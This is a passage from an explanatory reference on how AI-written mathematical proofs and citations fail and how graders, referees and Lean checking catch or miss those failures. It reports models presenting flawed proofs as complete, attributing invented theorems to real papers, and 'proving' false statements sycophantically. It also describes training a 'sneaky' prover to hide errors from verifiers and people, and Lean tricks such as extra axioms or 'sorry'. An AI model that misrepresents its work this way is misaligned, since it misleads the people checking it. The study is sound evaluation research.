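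When a model invents fewer references, misrepresentations of real sources can become a larger share of its errors, even if it describes those sources as accurately as before. Suppose a model without search gives 100 references, 20 of them invented, and misrepresents 10 of the 80 real works. Misrepresentations then make up a third of its 30 errors. With search, it invents only 2 references. If it still misrepresents one real work in eight, it misrepresents about 12 of the 98, and these make up about 86% of its errors.

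The shift that Feng and colleagues observed could therefore have occurred without the model describing real papers any less accurately. Onweller and colleagues' experiment gives better evidence of a decline, because support fell while nearly all the links still worked. But the experiment compared a little search with a lot, included no condition without search, and covered only two models.

Court records can't settle the question yet. Robert reports that Charlotin's count fell from 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 in the fourth by late November. Charlotin attributes the decline mostly to better models and tools. However, the counts combine all types of error, and the recent counts may rise as Charlotin finds more decisions.

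The database may also miss more misattributions than invented cases. An invented case strongly suggests that someone used AI, but a lawyer can misread a real case without using AI. If the court treats the error as an ordinary mistake, the database won't include it.

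## Research proofs that read well and fail

A proof can fail even when every source it cites exists and supports it, because one of its own steps may be false. If the argument depends on that step, the proof doesn't establish its conclusion, however careful the rest is, though the conclusion may still be true.

### How one false step hides

A well-known spoof proof concludes that all horses are the same colour. It uses *induction*, a method of proving a statement for every whole number. An induction first proves the statement for the number 1, then proves that whenever the statement holds for a number n, it also holds for n + 1. The statement therefore holds for 2, then for 3, and so on.

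Here the statement is that the horses in any group of n all have the same colour.

1. In a group of one horse, all the horses obviously have the same colour.
2. Suppose the statement holds for groups of n horses, and take a group of n + 1. Send the last horse away. The n horses left have the same colour. Bring it back and send the first horse away. Again, the n horses left have the same colour. The horses in the middle stayed both times, so the first and last horses both match them, and all n + 1 horses have the same colour.

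The inductive step works for six horses because four of them stay in the group both times a horse is removed. In a group of two, no horse stays both times, so nothing connects the colour of the first to the colour of the second. Going from one horse to two is the only step that fails, so if every pair of horses matched, the argument would correctly prove that all horses do.

A reader who tries the second part on six or sixty horses will find nothing wrong with it. They know to keep looking only because the conclusion is absurd. Readers of a new result in research mathematics have no such clue, because nobody knows in advance whether the result is true.

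### First Proof

Mathematicians set up the First Proof project to test AI systems on problems from their own research. They had solved the problems but not published the solutions, so a system could not find the answers online. *First Proof* (Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues, 2026) released the first ten problems in February 2026. The best public models had struggled with many of them when given one attempt.

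The organisers did not formally grade the answers that people then produced with AI. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (Liu, 2026) reports that experts judged about five of the solutions from an internal OpenAI model correct, and that a majority of assessors accepted six from Google DeepMind's Aletheia. These were not controlled tests. OpenAI's *First Proof submissions* acknowledges that staff picked the best of a few attempts for some problems.

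The organisers ran the second batch themselves. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes ten new problems, each with a human proof of at most eight pages. Several public models had failed to solve them in short preliminary tests. Four systems then had 24 hours to solve all ten without human help. One was OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, and the other three were *harnesses*, programs that call one or more models many times to plan, write and check a solution.

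Thirty mathematicians graded the results in June 2026. Two or three experts in the relevant field refereed each submission without knowing which system had written it. A submission passed if it was essentially flawless or needed only minor revisions, meaning that any competent specialist could fix its errors without the referee needing to see the correction. A correct solution could not fail for poor writing or missing citations alone.

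| System | Submissions | Essentially flawless | Minor revisions | Major revisions | Rejected | Cost, $ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | 9 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 3,186 |
| UCLA Moonshot Harness | 10 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 4 | 4,799 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | 10 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 117 |
| Princeton Momus | 10 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 9 | 1,014 |

Seventeen of the 39 submissions passed, and seven of the ten problems had at least one passing solution. ProofCouncil lost its tenth submission to a technical fault. Faults also disrupted Momus's run, so its result may understate what it can do.

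In at least four of the 22 failures, the system stated that its solution was incomplete, which made the failure easy to recognise and much less harmful. In most of the others, it presented its proof as complete.

### Where the referees found the errors

The referees repeatedly found that the systems had worked out routine steps in detail but glossed over the hardest one. For that step, a system might write that the claim followed from "standard arguments", or cite a paper that did not contain the result.

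The third problem shows the pattern well. Some coins have weights that add up to 1, and each coin lands heads with probability p. The problem is to find the values of p for which the coins that land heads have a total weight of at least p with probability at least p, whatever the weights.

Three coins, each weighing 1/3, are enough to rule out every value of p between 1/3 and 1/2. For example, if p is 0.4, one head weighs too little, so at least two coins must land heads. The probability of that is 3 × 0.4² × 0.6 + 0.4³ = 0.352, which is less than 0.4.

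The hard part is proving the property for smaller values. The mathematicians who set the problem had proved it for p up to 10⁻⁴⁶ by connecting it to a conjecture in combinatorics. They suspected that extending the proof to 1/3 might be as hard as proving that conjecture, which was still only partly solved after almost 40 years.

ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and the UCLA harness both produced proofs that purported to cover the whole range up to 1/3. The easy parts were correct. For the rest, each proof relied on two *lemmas* (intermediate results) cited to published papers, but the referees could not find the lemmas in those papers. The referees constructed a counterexample to one of the UCLA harness's lemmas. Even a slightly weaker version of one of ChatGPT's lemmas would have implied a form of another open conjecture.

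ProofCouncil passed review on the same problem by proving the property only for certain values, such as 1/3 and 1/4. The referees judged the mathematics correct and partly new.

In a geometry problem, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro stated a "Quoted Theorem" that was essentially the result it had to prove. It attributed the theorem to Proposition 9.1 of an earlier paper by Larry Guth, the mathematician who had set the problem. The paper contains no such statement. The rest of the proof was correct but trivial, because the system had assumed the answer.

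A smaller misquotation can be just as damaging. Another problem was to determine whether a certain random process can have more than one equilibrium. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro cited a result as holding for every starting point, when it holds only for *almost every* starting point, which allows exceptions with total probability zero. It had called the stronger property the "key point" of the proof. The referees noted that a non-expert would struggle to find this error.

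An unsupported step can also be true. In a problem on matroids, which are abstract versions of independence in geometry, ProofCouncil presented a crucial claim as a known fact. Of the two papers it cited, one proved only a special case and the other was irrelevant. The referees thought the claim was probably true, but after spending a long time on it, they concluded that proving it would take substantial work. They rejected the submission after debating whether major revisions could fix it.

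The quality of the writing was a poor guide to whether a proof was correct. The referees found ChatGPT 5.5 Pro's solution to the matroid problem generally clear, but rejected it because it had a vague paragraph where the crucial step should have been. They rated its solution to a problem on lattices essentially flawless, although one of them called it "not well written".

Banerjee and Bhattacharjee found similar faults when they analysed the problem-setters' comments on the first batch. In one example, a model had to smooth a surface made of flat faces. It correctly showed how to smooth the surface near each corner, but never checked that the smoothed pieces fitted together where they overlapped. Because the error was an omission, the proof contained no false sentence for a reader to find.

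They also examined eight proofs by Gemini 2.5 Flash, including the one whose false "fundamental result" appeared at the start of this reference. Each proof depended on at least one unjustified claim. The researchers searched for phrases such as "well-known" and "standard argument", then had another model judge the sentences containing them. This caught an unjustified claim in only four proofs. In the other four, the model had applied a real theorem or a familiar calculation in a setting where it did not hold, and no such phrase signalled the problem.

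### What expert refereeing costs

If all 30 referees worked both days of their meeting, they spent about one and a half expert-days on each of the 39 submissions. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro's ten solutions cost an average of $12 each to produce. According to Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences, First Proof's founder, Mohammed Abouzaid, named "how hard it is to check these solutions" as one of the batch's main findings.

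The systems' writing made the proofs harder to check. None of the systems drew a diagram for problems where a mathematician would expect one. The UCLA harness used the word "admissible" throughout one solution without defining it, so the referees had to infer its meaning. Another UCLA solution was correct, but a referee wrote that its technical arguments were so interwoven that it was difficult to check line by line. Repairing a flawed proof can take even longer than checking it. One referee estimated that an expert would need between two days and a week to rewrite a ProofCouncil submission whose basic approach was sound.

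Referees can also make mistakes. Using two or three independent experts reduces the risk that all of them miss the same false step, but the organisers did not measure how often a faulty proof passed.

AI systems can now write proofs far faster than experts can referee them. Liu reports that on October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an internal model, about half of them unverified. The company withdrew three the next day, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). A sign error had invalidated an argument in one manuscript, and the other two depended on its construction. OpenAI revised another 14 within days.

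Refereeing all 722 at a day and a half each would take about 1,100 expert-days. The true figure could be much higher, because the second batch limited submissions to 12 pages and its referees had human solutions to compare them with. These few corrections are therefore weak evidence of how many errors remain in the manuscripts.

### The third batch and the option to abstain

First Proof tested five systems on ten more problems in October 2026. The human proofs could now be up to 12 pages long. Thirty experts graded the anonymous submissions, giving separate scores for correctness, exposition and attribution.

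First Proof (2026) reports in its press release that ProofCouncil, now running mainly on OpenAI's newer models, solved nine of the ten problems, and that GPT-6 Astra on its own solved seven. At least one system solved each problem. The fifth system, Humanize, used Kimi K3, an *open-weight* model that anyone can download and run. All of Humanize's submissions had major errors, and the run cost about $2,000.

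Citations remained weaker than the mathematics. The referees judged the citations adequate in only 4 of GPT-6 Astra's 10 solutions and 7 of ProofCouncil's, although they noted a substantial improvement over earlier models. Even when a proof is correct, poor citations make the results it borrows harder to check.

The organisers also introduced negative scores to encourage systems to give no answer instead of a wrong one. Correctness scores ran from −1 to 1, a missing submission scored 0, and a solution counted as correct if it scored at least 0.5.

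Suppose a right answer scores 1, a wrong one −1, and an abstention 0. If a system has probability q of being right, its expected score from answering is q − (1 − q), or 2q − 1, so answering beats abstaining only if q is above one half. If wrong answers scored 0 instead, answering would beat abstaining whenever there was any chance of being right. Kalai and colleagues criticised ordinary benchmarks for creating this incentive to guess.

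*Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the number of problems each system solved, based on the full report. The last column of the table applies the simplified scoring above. The real totals will differ because referees could give scores between −1 and 1.

| System | Submitted | Correct | Not correct | Simplified score |
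|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | 10 | 9 | 1 | 8 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 10 | 7 | 3 | 4 |
| Siege | 5 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| MerLean | 10 | 4 | 6 | −2 |
| Humanize | 10 | 0 | 10 | −10 |

Only Siege, Anthropic's harness for Claude Opus 5.5, declined any problems. It skipped five and solved three of the five it attempted. MerLean solved four but has a lower simplified score because its other six answers were not correct. Humanize scored lower than it would have if it had submitted no answers.

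The results chart in First Proof's *Third Batch Benchmark* (2026) marks no missing submissions for the other four systems. The second batch had only one missing submission, caused by a technical fault, so deliberate abstentions rose from zero to five. All five came from a system that had not taken part before. ProofCouncil and OpenAI's model, the two entrants with results from both batches, did not start to abstain when the scoring changed.

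This is weak evidence about negative scoring in general. The penalty can change a system's answers only if its developers design or instruct the system to account for the penalty, and if the system can estimate whether its proof is right. OpenAI's prompt for the second batch included the instruction "do not return until a complete proof is achieved", which left little room for abstaining. Siege may also have withheld some correct answers, since nobody knows how its attempts at the other five problems would have scored.

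### Correct answers to the wrong question

Thomas Bloom's online database collects more than a thousand problems left by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh et al., 2026) describes a December 2025 run of Aletheia on the 700 problems that the database then listed as open. Aletheia's automatic checker narrowed the responses to 212 candidates. Mathematicians graded 200 of these as right or wrong and found the other 12 ambiguous.

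| Result | Responses | Share, % |
|---|---|---|
| Fundamentally flawed | 137 | 68.5 |
| Technically correct, but for an unintended question | 50 | 25.0 |
| Correct for the intended question | 13 | 6.5 |

Sixty-three responses were technically correct, but 50 of them (79%) did not answer the question Erdős meant to ask. Even if a reader checked every step of a response and found no mistake, there was only about a one in five chance that it solved the intended problem.

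These 50 responses contain a separate kind of plausible error. A careful reader can eventually find the step that fails in the horse proof, but here the proof is valid and its conclusion is true. The reader has to compare the statement proved with the one intended, much as a programmer has to notice that `pstdev` correctly computes a quantity other than the one requested.

Most of the mismatches came from mathematical terms with more than one accepted meaning. Bloom's website explains which meanings it uses, but the researchers had not given Aletheia those explanations. For example, Jiang and colleagues mention two definitions of a "complete" sequence of numbers. One requires every sufficiently large whole number to be a sum of different terms of the sequence, while the stricter one requires this of every positive whole number.

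The sequence 2, 3, 4, 5 and so on is complete under the first definition but not the second, because no sum of its terms equals 1. A model asked whether a complete sequence of positive whole numbers can leave out 1 can correctly prove that the answer is yes under the first definition or no under the second, and still misread the question by using the definition the asker didn't mean.

In other cases the problem was too easy as written because the website or Erdős's own papers had left out a condition or copied something incorrectly. For problem 75, Aletheia correctly solved a nontrivial question that the database had transcribed accurately from one of Erdős's papers. Outside experts then pointed out that Erdős had misstated the problem in that paper. A human solver could have made the same mistake, so not all of the 50 responses show a fault in the model.

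Systems in First Proof also answered a different question from the one posed, with less justification. On Guth's geometry problem, the UCLA harness proved a weaker theorem that followed from standard facts. On a problem in operator algebras, Momus invented a definition of the central concept and cited a paper written before anyone had defined that concept in that setting. Banerjee and Bhattacharjee report that a model in the first batch replaced the polynomials in the question with a related, better-known family.

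Feng and colleagues spent longer finding out whether the solutions addressed the intended problems, and whether someone had already published them, than on any other stage, including checking the proofs. During this work, the number of apparently new solutions fell from nine to five. The final 13 consisted of those five, three that Aletheia had rediscovered, and five for which it had found an existing solution in the literature. The researchers thought none of the five new results would merit a research paper on its own. A proof checker would not have caught a solution to the wrong problem, since it verifies a proof of whatever formal statement it is given.

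### Rising success rates and the remaining errors

Success rates have risen quickly. Between June and October 2026, OpenAI's model went from solving five problems to solving seven, and its cost for the whole batch fell from $117 to $36. ProofCouncil went from six to nine. Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* put the best June result at "six or seven". First Proof's own comparison implies seven, evidently because the organisers thought ProofCouncil would probably have solved the problem it lost to the technical fault.

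The batches used different problems, with only ten in each, so a change of two could partly reflect which problems the organisers chose. But the organisers had also raised the maximum length of the human proofs, and results elsewhere show the same rapid progress. In May an internal OpenAI model disproved a conjecture of Erdős about distances between points in the plane. Liu reports that in November Levent Alpöge released a proof, found with Claude and formalised in Lean, of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the best-known problems in mathematics.

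A proof from a leading system therefore deserves more trust than one from early 2026, at least on problems like those in First Proof. But the success rate does not carry over to harder problems. *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) tested five models on 68 open Erdős problems chosen for their interest and difficulty, with a budget of $300 per problem. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two, and the other four models solved none. As systems improve, people will give them harder problems, so the share of incorrect proofs among those mathematicians receive may fall more slowly than the error rate on a fixed set of problems.

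A higher success rate doesn't show that the remaining errors are easier to see. Models may eliminate crude mistakes first, which would leave a larger share of subtle ones. We can't tell from the published scores whether this happens, because they count failed proofs without measuring how long a referee needed to find each fault.

Referees also have to do more work to find each error as errors become rarer. If half of all submissions are wrong, referees find one faulty proof for every two they read, which takes about three expert-days at the second batch's pace. If one in ten is wrong, they have to read ten, which takes about 15. A mathematician who has just read nine correct proofs may be tempted to skim the tenth.

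Small error rates matter when results build on one another, as the three withdrawn OpenAI manuscripts did. Suppose a theorem depends on ten lemmas, each with an independent 90% chance of having a correct proof. The chance that all ten proofs are correct is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. Raising that to about 90% would require a 99% chance for each lemma.

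## Language models as graders of proofs and code

Expert refereeing is slow, so researchers increasingly use one language model to check another's work. A model can work through long calculations that a hurried person would skip. Scientific American reports that, on one First Proof problem, an AI system completed an argument that the people who posed the problem had thought of but found too tedious to pursue.

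A model that only reads a proof consults nothing outside it, so it is not an external check. Like any other reader, it judges the proof's surface form, and it may have learned the same errors as the model that wrote the proof. A grader is closer to an external check if it can look up cited theorems, run code or consult a reference solution, but it can also misuse these aids.

### A test on 48 flawed proofs

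*Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection* (Mahdavi, Kisacanin and colleagues, November 2025) describes using GPT-5 to grade solutions to two hard problems from the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO). A weaker model had written 24 solutions to each problem, and all 48 contained critical errors. GPT-5 accepted seven of them. The paper gives GPT-5's accuracy as 87.2%, but 41 correct rejections out of 48 is 85.4%.

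One of the accepted proofs concerns the rows of Pascal's triangle. The problem is to find every k for which the sum of the kth powers of the numbers in row n is divisible by n + 1, whatever n is. For example, row 2 is 1, 2, 1. With k = 2 the sum is 1 + 4 + 1 = 6, which is divisible by 3, but with k = 1 it is 4, which is not. The proof reaches the correct answer, which is all even k.

Its argument for even k starts from the fact that the sum equals the number of tables of 0s and 1s with n rows, k columns and the same number of 1s in every column. The proof places the rows of a table around a circle with n + 1 positions and puts a marker in the remaining position. Rotating the circle always produces n + 1 different arrangements, so the total number of arrangements is divisible by n + 1.

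The proof then claims that there are as many arrangements as tables. In fact there are n + 1 times as many, because the marker can go in any position. For n = 2 and k = 2, there are 6 tables and 18 arrangements. The divisibility comes entirely from the marker, so it is not evidence about the tables.

The mistake is easy to detect because the argument never uses the fact that k is even. If the argument were valid, it would also show that 4 is divisible by 3. But GPT-5 wrote that the counting was clear and that the conclusion "matches the ground truth".

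Neither giving GPT-5 a reference solution nor taking a majority vote of five judgments stopped it from accepting flawed proofs. If each judgment had an independent 7 in 48 chance of accepting a flawed proof, a majority of five would have accepted only about 2.5% of the proofs, or roughly one of the 48. Since voting did not help, GPT-5 was probably making the same mistakes on the same proofs each time.

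### When correct proofs are rare

Even with an accuracy of 85%, how likely an accepted proof is to be correct depends on how common correct proofs are, as with flags for fabricated references. Suppose 5 of 100 proofs are correct, and the grader accepts all 5 along with 7 in every 48 flawed proofs. It then accepts about 13.9 of the 95 flawed proofs, so only 5 of every 18.9 accepted proofs are correct, or about 26%. The table repeats the calculation for other shares of correct proofs.

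| Correct proofs per 100 | Flawed proofs accepted | Accepted proofs that are correct, % |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 7.3 | 87 |
| 20 | 11.7 | 63 |
| 5 | 13.9 | 26 |
| 1 | 14.4 | 6 |

The same grader is therefore much less trustworthy on hard problems, where correct proofs are rare, even if its error rates stay the same. Those rates may also rise. The figure of 7 in 48 comes from only two problems, so it is a rough guide at best.

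Generating many attempts makes it more likely that the grader will accept a flawed proof. If a system writes 24 flawed proofs of one theorem and each has an independent 7 in 48 chance of acceptance, the grader will accept at least one of them about 98% of the time. A user who sees only the accepted proof cannot know that the other 23 failed.

### Surface features and strictness

A grader can score higher than a language model without following the mathematics. Mahdavi and colleagues tested a crude rule on proofs that people had marked as right or wrong. The rule accepted a proof only if it contained three hyphens in a row and its problem did not contain the word "triangle". It was right 65.1% of the time, compared with 61.4% for GPT-4.1.

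The rule worked because models often fail at geometry, and because OpenAI's reasoning models, which wrote more of the correct proofs, separated sections with hyphens. A grader can learn such patterns during training, but they will stop working when a different model writes the proofs.

Mahdavi and colleagues also trained a small model on human verdicts. On a separate set of competition proofs, the share of its accepted proofs that were correct rose from 22.9% to 54.0%. On a set of solutions with numerical answers, half of them right and half wrong, the share of accepted solutions with the right answer rose only from 60.4% to 62.6%, which was within the margin of error. The researchers suspect the model had mostly learned to recognise faults of style, such as missing justifications.

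The wording of the prompt can also affect whether a model tends to accept wrong proofs or reject correct ones. When asked to review each step, the open model GPT-OSS-120B accepted 95% of the correct competition proofs, but fewer than half of the proofs it accepted were correct. When told to act as a strict olympiad examiner, it accepted only 45% of the correct proofs, but 94% of the proofs it accepted were correct.

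### Planted errors

In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) planted errors in correct solutions to the six USAMO 2025 problems, because real mistakes vary in ways that researchers can't control. They chose errors that should lower the grade by a specific number of points under marking schemes from MathArena, a project that tests models on competition mathematics. The resulting test, Trojan-Bench(H), contains 48 solutions with expert grades from 0 to 7.

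The researchers measured agreement with *quadratic weighted kappa*, which is 1 − D/C. D is the average squared difference between two sets of grades, and C is the value expected if the same grades were paired at random. A score of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Because the differences are squared, one error of four points counts as much as 16 errors of one point.

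Two human experts' grades had an agreement score of 0.76. Given a reference solution and the marking scheme, every model scored below 0.70 for agreement with the expert grades. Without these aids, the best model scored 0.53. Some smaller models did better without the reference solution because, when given it, they failed to follow it and invented things instead.

Graders were often too generous. With both aids and a majority vote of 16 judgments, Gemini 3 Pro gave 1.4 points too many on average and Kimi K2.5 gave 2.2 too many, although DeepSeek V4 Flash was slightly too harsh. Voting did not improve Gemini 3 Pro's agreement with the experts, which was 0.45 with or without it. However, the researchers had set the models to vary little between attempts, which limits how much voting can help.

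A more elaborate procedure helped some models. The model first wrote a defence of every possible grade from 0 to 7, then repeatedly judged which defence was fairest, with more attempts for the promising grades. This raised Gemini 3 Pro's agreement to 0.63, but DeepSeek V4 Flash's only from 0.64 to 0.66. The procedure also needs a reference solution, which nobody has for a new theorem.

### Proofs of false statements

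Graders are asked to look for mistakes. *BrokenMath* (Petrov, Dekoninck and Vechev, 2025) instead tested whether models notice a mistake when the request assumes there is none. A model changed problems from 2025 competitions into plausible false statements. An expert who had won a medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad then refined the statements and discarded the obviously false ones, leaving 504.

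One original problem asks for all functions that satisfy a certain equation. The only solution is the function that is zero everywhere, but the altered version asks for a proof that another exists. The best response disproves the altered statement and recovers the original theorem. Petrov and colleagues called a response *sycophantic* if it missed the flaw and "proved" the false statement.

When *BrokenMath* gave models false statements to prove, GPT-5 tried to prove them least often, in 29.0% of cases, and DeepSeek-V3.1 most often, in 70.2%. The paper's 2026 conference version still lists GPT-5 as the best model, so the results do not cover the much stronger models released since. A language model classified the responses, and its labels matched human labels on 95% of a sample of 250.

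The rate was higher on problems that required a proof, where GPT-5 "proved" 38.9% of the false statements. GPT-5 also accepted a larger share of the false statements when it had not solved the original problem (47.7%) than when it had (21.5%). This is a problem for anyone who wants a model to check mathematics beyond its own ability.

DeepSeek-V3.1 accepted more false statements than any other model tested, yet it had the third-highest score on the original problems. A model that is good at solving problems may therefore still be bad at rejecting false statements. Changing the prompt and training on examples of good responses each reduced how often models accepted them, but neither stopped it entirely.

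### Checking one piece at a time

A long proof can distract a grader from its one false step. Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, therefore divide the proof before checking it:

1. A model rewrites the proof as short modules, each with its own premises, conclusion and argument, all in ordinary language.
2. The model checks each module separately, on the assumption that the modules it relies on are correct.
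3. The model combines the objections into a verdict, according to how strict the user wants it to be.
4. The system repeats the process and rejects the proof if any run finds an error.

In one olympiad solution, an early result showed that a set could not contain both a number and its negative. A later step treated this as proof that all the nonzero numbers in the set had the same sign. That does not follow, since the set could contain 1 and −2. The model detected the difference when the early result was written out beside the later step.

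Barkallah and colleagues tested the method on research mathematics using submissions from the second First Proof batch. They left out one weak system and kept only proofs on which the referees agreed, which left 16 proofs. Thirteen of these were flawed, and the referees had identified 24 distinct errors in them. GPT-5.5 graded the proofs and could search the web, except for the First Proof site.

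In a single run, the method found 66% of the errors the referees had reported, compared with 54% for GPT-5.5 grading the original text, a difference of about three errors. About three quarters of each method's objections matched something the referees had reported. More runs raised the method's share to 71% but barely helped the ordinary grader, which suggests that it kept missing the same errors. Another model decided which objections matched, so the scores depend partly on its judgment.

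The researchers also collected 100 mathematics papers whose authors had later corrected a total of 109 errors. With a smaller model, GPT-5.4 mini, both methods still missed roughly 40% of these errors after eight runs. They also flagged several other possible errors per paper, some of which may have been real, since the authors had not necessarily found every error.

In *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification*, Sun (2026) required the grader to look for faults and, for each step, to write out a fuller argument and list everything the step relied on. If the step used an outside theorem, the grader had to state the theorem exactly, give a proof or a source, and explain why it applied. The grader could not replace a faulty argument with a better one of its own.

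Sun tested this on 21 proofs from First Proof's first batch, 11 valid and 10 flawed. The table gives averages over three trials. A rejection of a flawed proof counted only if the grader also identified a faulty step.

| Method | Valid proofs accepted, of 11 | Flawed proofs rejected, of 10 | Correct, of 21 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, whole proof | 8.3 | 7.7 | 16 |
| Codex 5.4, whole proof | 7.3 | 8 | 15.3 |
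| Codex 5.4, one sentence at a time | 9 | 9 | 18 |
| Codex 5.4, fuller argument for each step | 8 | 10 | 18 |

Writing out each step eliminated false acceptances, but reading one sentence at a time gave the same total. The two methods differed on only one of the ten flawed proofs. A grader that accepted one flawed proof in five on average would still reject all ten about 11% of the time.

The three false alarms came from conventions left unstated in the proofs. In one problem, the stated condition allowed zeros on the diagonal of a matrix, so the grader objected to dividing by those entries. The experts had assumed the entries were positive. A human referee from another field might have raised the same objection.

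Sun also found that Gemini 3.1 Pro classified all 21 proofs correctly when simply asked to find flaws or gaps. The model may be an excellent grader, but the proofs and expert comments were already public, and Sun suspects it had learned from them. When a test uses published verdicts, it is hard to tell whether a grader is skilled or has learned from those verdicts.

### Experts check the flags

If experts review only the errors that a grader reports, they can measure its false alarms but not its false acceptances. *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, November 2026) illustrates this. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote three proofs of each of the 465 propositions in Euclid's *Elements*, 1,395 in total. AI graders flagged 29 of these as wrong, and two of the study's authors confirmed 26 of the errors.

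All three false alarms concerned two propositions about square numbers. The grader had compared the AI proofs with the classic English edition, which also proves the case of cubes, and marked the proofs down for omitting that case, even though the propositions don't mention it. A reference solution can therefore cause false alarms if a grader treats everything in it as a requirement.

The experts also looked at 18 proofs that had passed but took a different route from Euclid's, and found no errors. They did not review the other 1,348 proofs, so nobody knows how many errors remain. The grader's instructions were to presume a proof valid and reject it only for certain kinds of fault, which makes false alarms less likely and false acceptances more likely.

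The first grading pass flagged 18 proofs, 15 of them correctly, but accepted 11 faulty proofs that a separate check for contradictions in the geometry then caught. In these proofs, each step could look sound on its own even though the steps together placed points or lines inconsistently. Sun's method, which checks steps separately, could miss the same kind of error.

A second model can also be told to attack a result. In *Theorist Toolbox* (Koren, 2026), Claude Opus 4.8 proposed results in economic theory and OpenAI's Codex tried to refute them. A person sorted through the objections, and numerical simulations ran alongside. This process caught three false claims, including one about whether a payment scheme would balance its budget. Koren also had Claude write a single careful proof without a second model. That output looked the most finished but had been checked the least. The comparison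 covers one problem, and Koren warns that the paper's mathematics remains unverified.

### Critics for code

Running a program gives a grader evidence beyond the code itself, but early critic models mostly relied on reading. OpenAI described one of them, CriticGPT, in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024). Contractors inserted subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written, then described each bug as if they had found it in a review. This gave the researchers known errors to compare with the model's criticisms.

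CriticGPT caught more bugs than contractors paid to review code. When the code contained ChatGPT's mistakes rather than inserted ones, raters preferred model-written criticisms to human ones 63% of the time. The model also reported bugs that did not exist. People working with CriticGPT reported fewer of these than the model did alone and still found about as many real bugs.

OpenAI's *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (2025) describes a newer code reviewer for its coding agent, Codex. The reviewer can search the whole project and run code, so it can look up how a function behaves or test a suspected bug. OpenAI accepted that it would miss some bugs in exchange for fewer false alarms, reasoning that programmers stop using a reviewer that wastes their time. When the reviewer reports no bugs, that is therefore weak evidence that the code is correct.

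A reported bug is much easier to trust if the reviewer supplies an input on which the program fails, because anyone can repeat the test. For the `pstdev` mistake, the reviewer could run the function on the eight measurements and show that it returns 2.00 instead of 2.14. But the reviewer must first recognise that the user wanted the standard deviation of a sample, which running the code does not reveal.

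### Learning from deliberately wrong solutions

Another approach is to train the writer and the grader together. In a *prover-verifier game*, one model (the prover) writes solutions and a weaker one (the verifier) judges them. Kirchner and colleagues applied the idea to grade-school mathematics in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024). The problems had known answers, so a program could check whether each solution reached the right one.

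In each round of training, the researchers first trained the verifier to predict whether a solution was correct, and then trained the prover in two roles. The "helpful" role earned a reward for correct solutions that the verifier scored highly, and the "sneaky" role earned one for wrong solutions that it scored highly. The researchers then trained the next verifier on both kinds of solution, including the errors that the previous one had missed.

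Over the rounds, the verifier became harder to fool and the helpful solutions became more accurate. The helpful solutions also became easier to check, and people with limited time judged them more accurately. By contrast, training a model only to reach correct answers had made its solutions harder to follow.

People became worse at spotting errors in the sneaky solutions, so the same training that produced clearer solutions also produced more convincing wrong ones. A developer can keep the helpful role and discard the sneaky one, but the result shows that a model can learn to hide errors from people by training against a small verifier.

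The method also depends on knowing which solutions are wrong. A stored answer is usually enough to check a grade-school problem, but research proofs seldom have one. Barkallah and colleagues suggest training provers to write directly in short modules with explicit premises. This would make proofs easier for the verifier to parse, but it would still have to check whether each module is true.

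## Formal proofs of the wrong statement

Proof checkers such as Lean check each step of a proof so that language models don't have to, but writing formal proofs used to be very slow. A formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to pack equal spheres, took about 20 years of human work (Hales, 2026, *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*). In September 2026 Anthropic announced that its models had formalised Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, producing 13 million lines. Nobody will read all of them, but the proof can still be trusted if the checker works and the theorem at the end is the one people wanted.

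### How Lean checks a proof

Lean treats a statement as a *type* and a proof of it as a *term*, a piece of code that has that type. Much as a type checker tests ordinary code, Lean tests whether a proof fits its statement. Here is a complete example:

`theorem swap (p q : Prop) : p ∧ q → q ∧ p := fun h => ⟨h.2, h.1⟩`

The statement is `p ∧ q → q ∧ p`, meaning that if p and q both hold, then q and p both hold. The proof is the function after `:=`. It takes `h`, a proof of "p and q", and returns its two halves in reverse order. If the function were written with `⟨h.1, h.2⟩` instead, it would return a proof of "p and q", which is the wrong type, so Lean would report an error.

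For longer proofs, authors mostly write *tactics*, commands that generate the term. A tactic can contain bugs, so Lean passes the finished term to its *kernel*, a small program that checks it using the basic logical rules. Most proofs also use Mathlib, a shared library with nearly 300,000 theorems and over 100,000 definitions.

Every proof starts from *axioms*, which Lean accepts without proof. Lean has three standard ones, and mathematicians rarely object to them. One of them lets a proof choose an element from any nonempty collection. But an author can add others, such as the claim that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, and then "prove" that famous open conjecture in one line. Authors can also write `sorry` in place of a missing proof, and Lean will accept the rest of the file with a warning.

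The command `#print axioms` reveals both tricks. It lists every axiom a theorem depends on, even indirectly, and a `sorry` anywhere in the chain appears as `sorryAx`.

Stricter checks exist for proofs by untrusted authors. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* distinguishes honest proofs, which may contain mistakes, from malicious ones, which exploit bugs or mislead the reader. It puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the malicious category. For these, it recommends Comparator, a tool that checks a proof against a separate copy of the statement.

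### What acceptance settles

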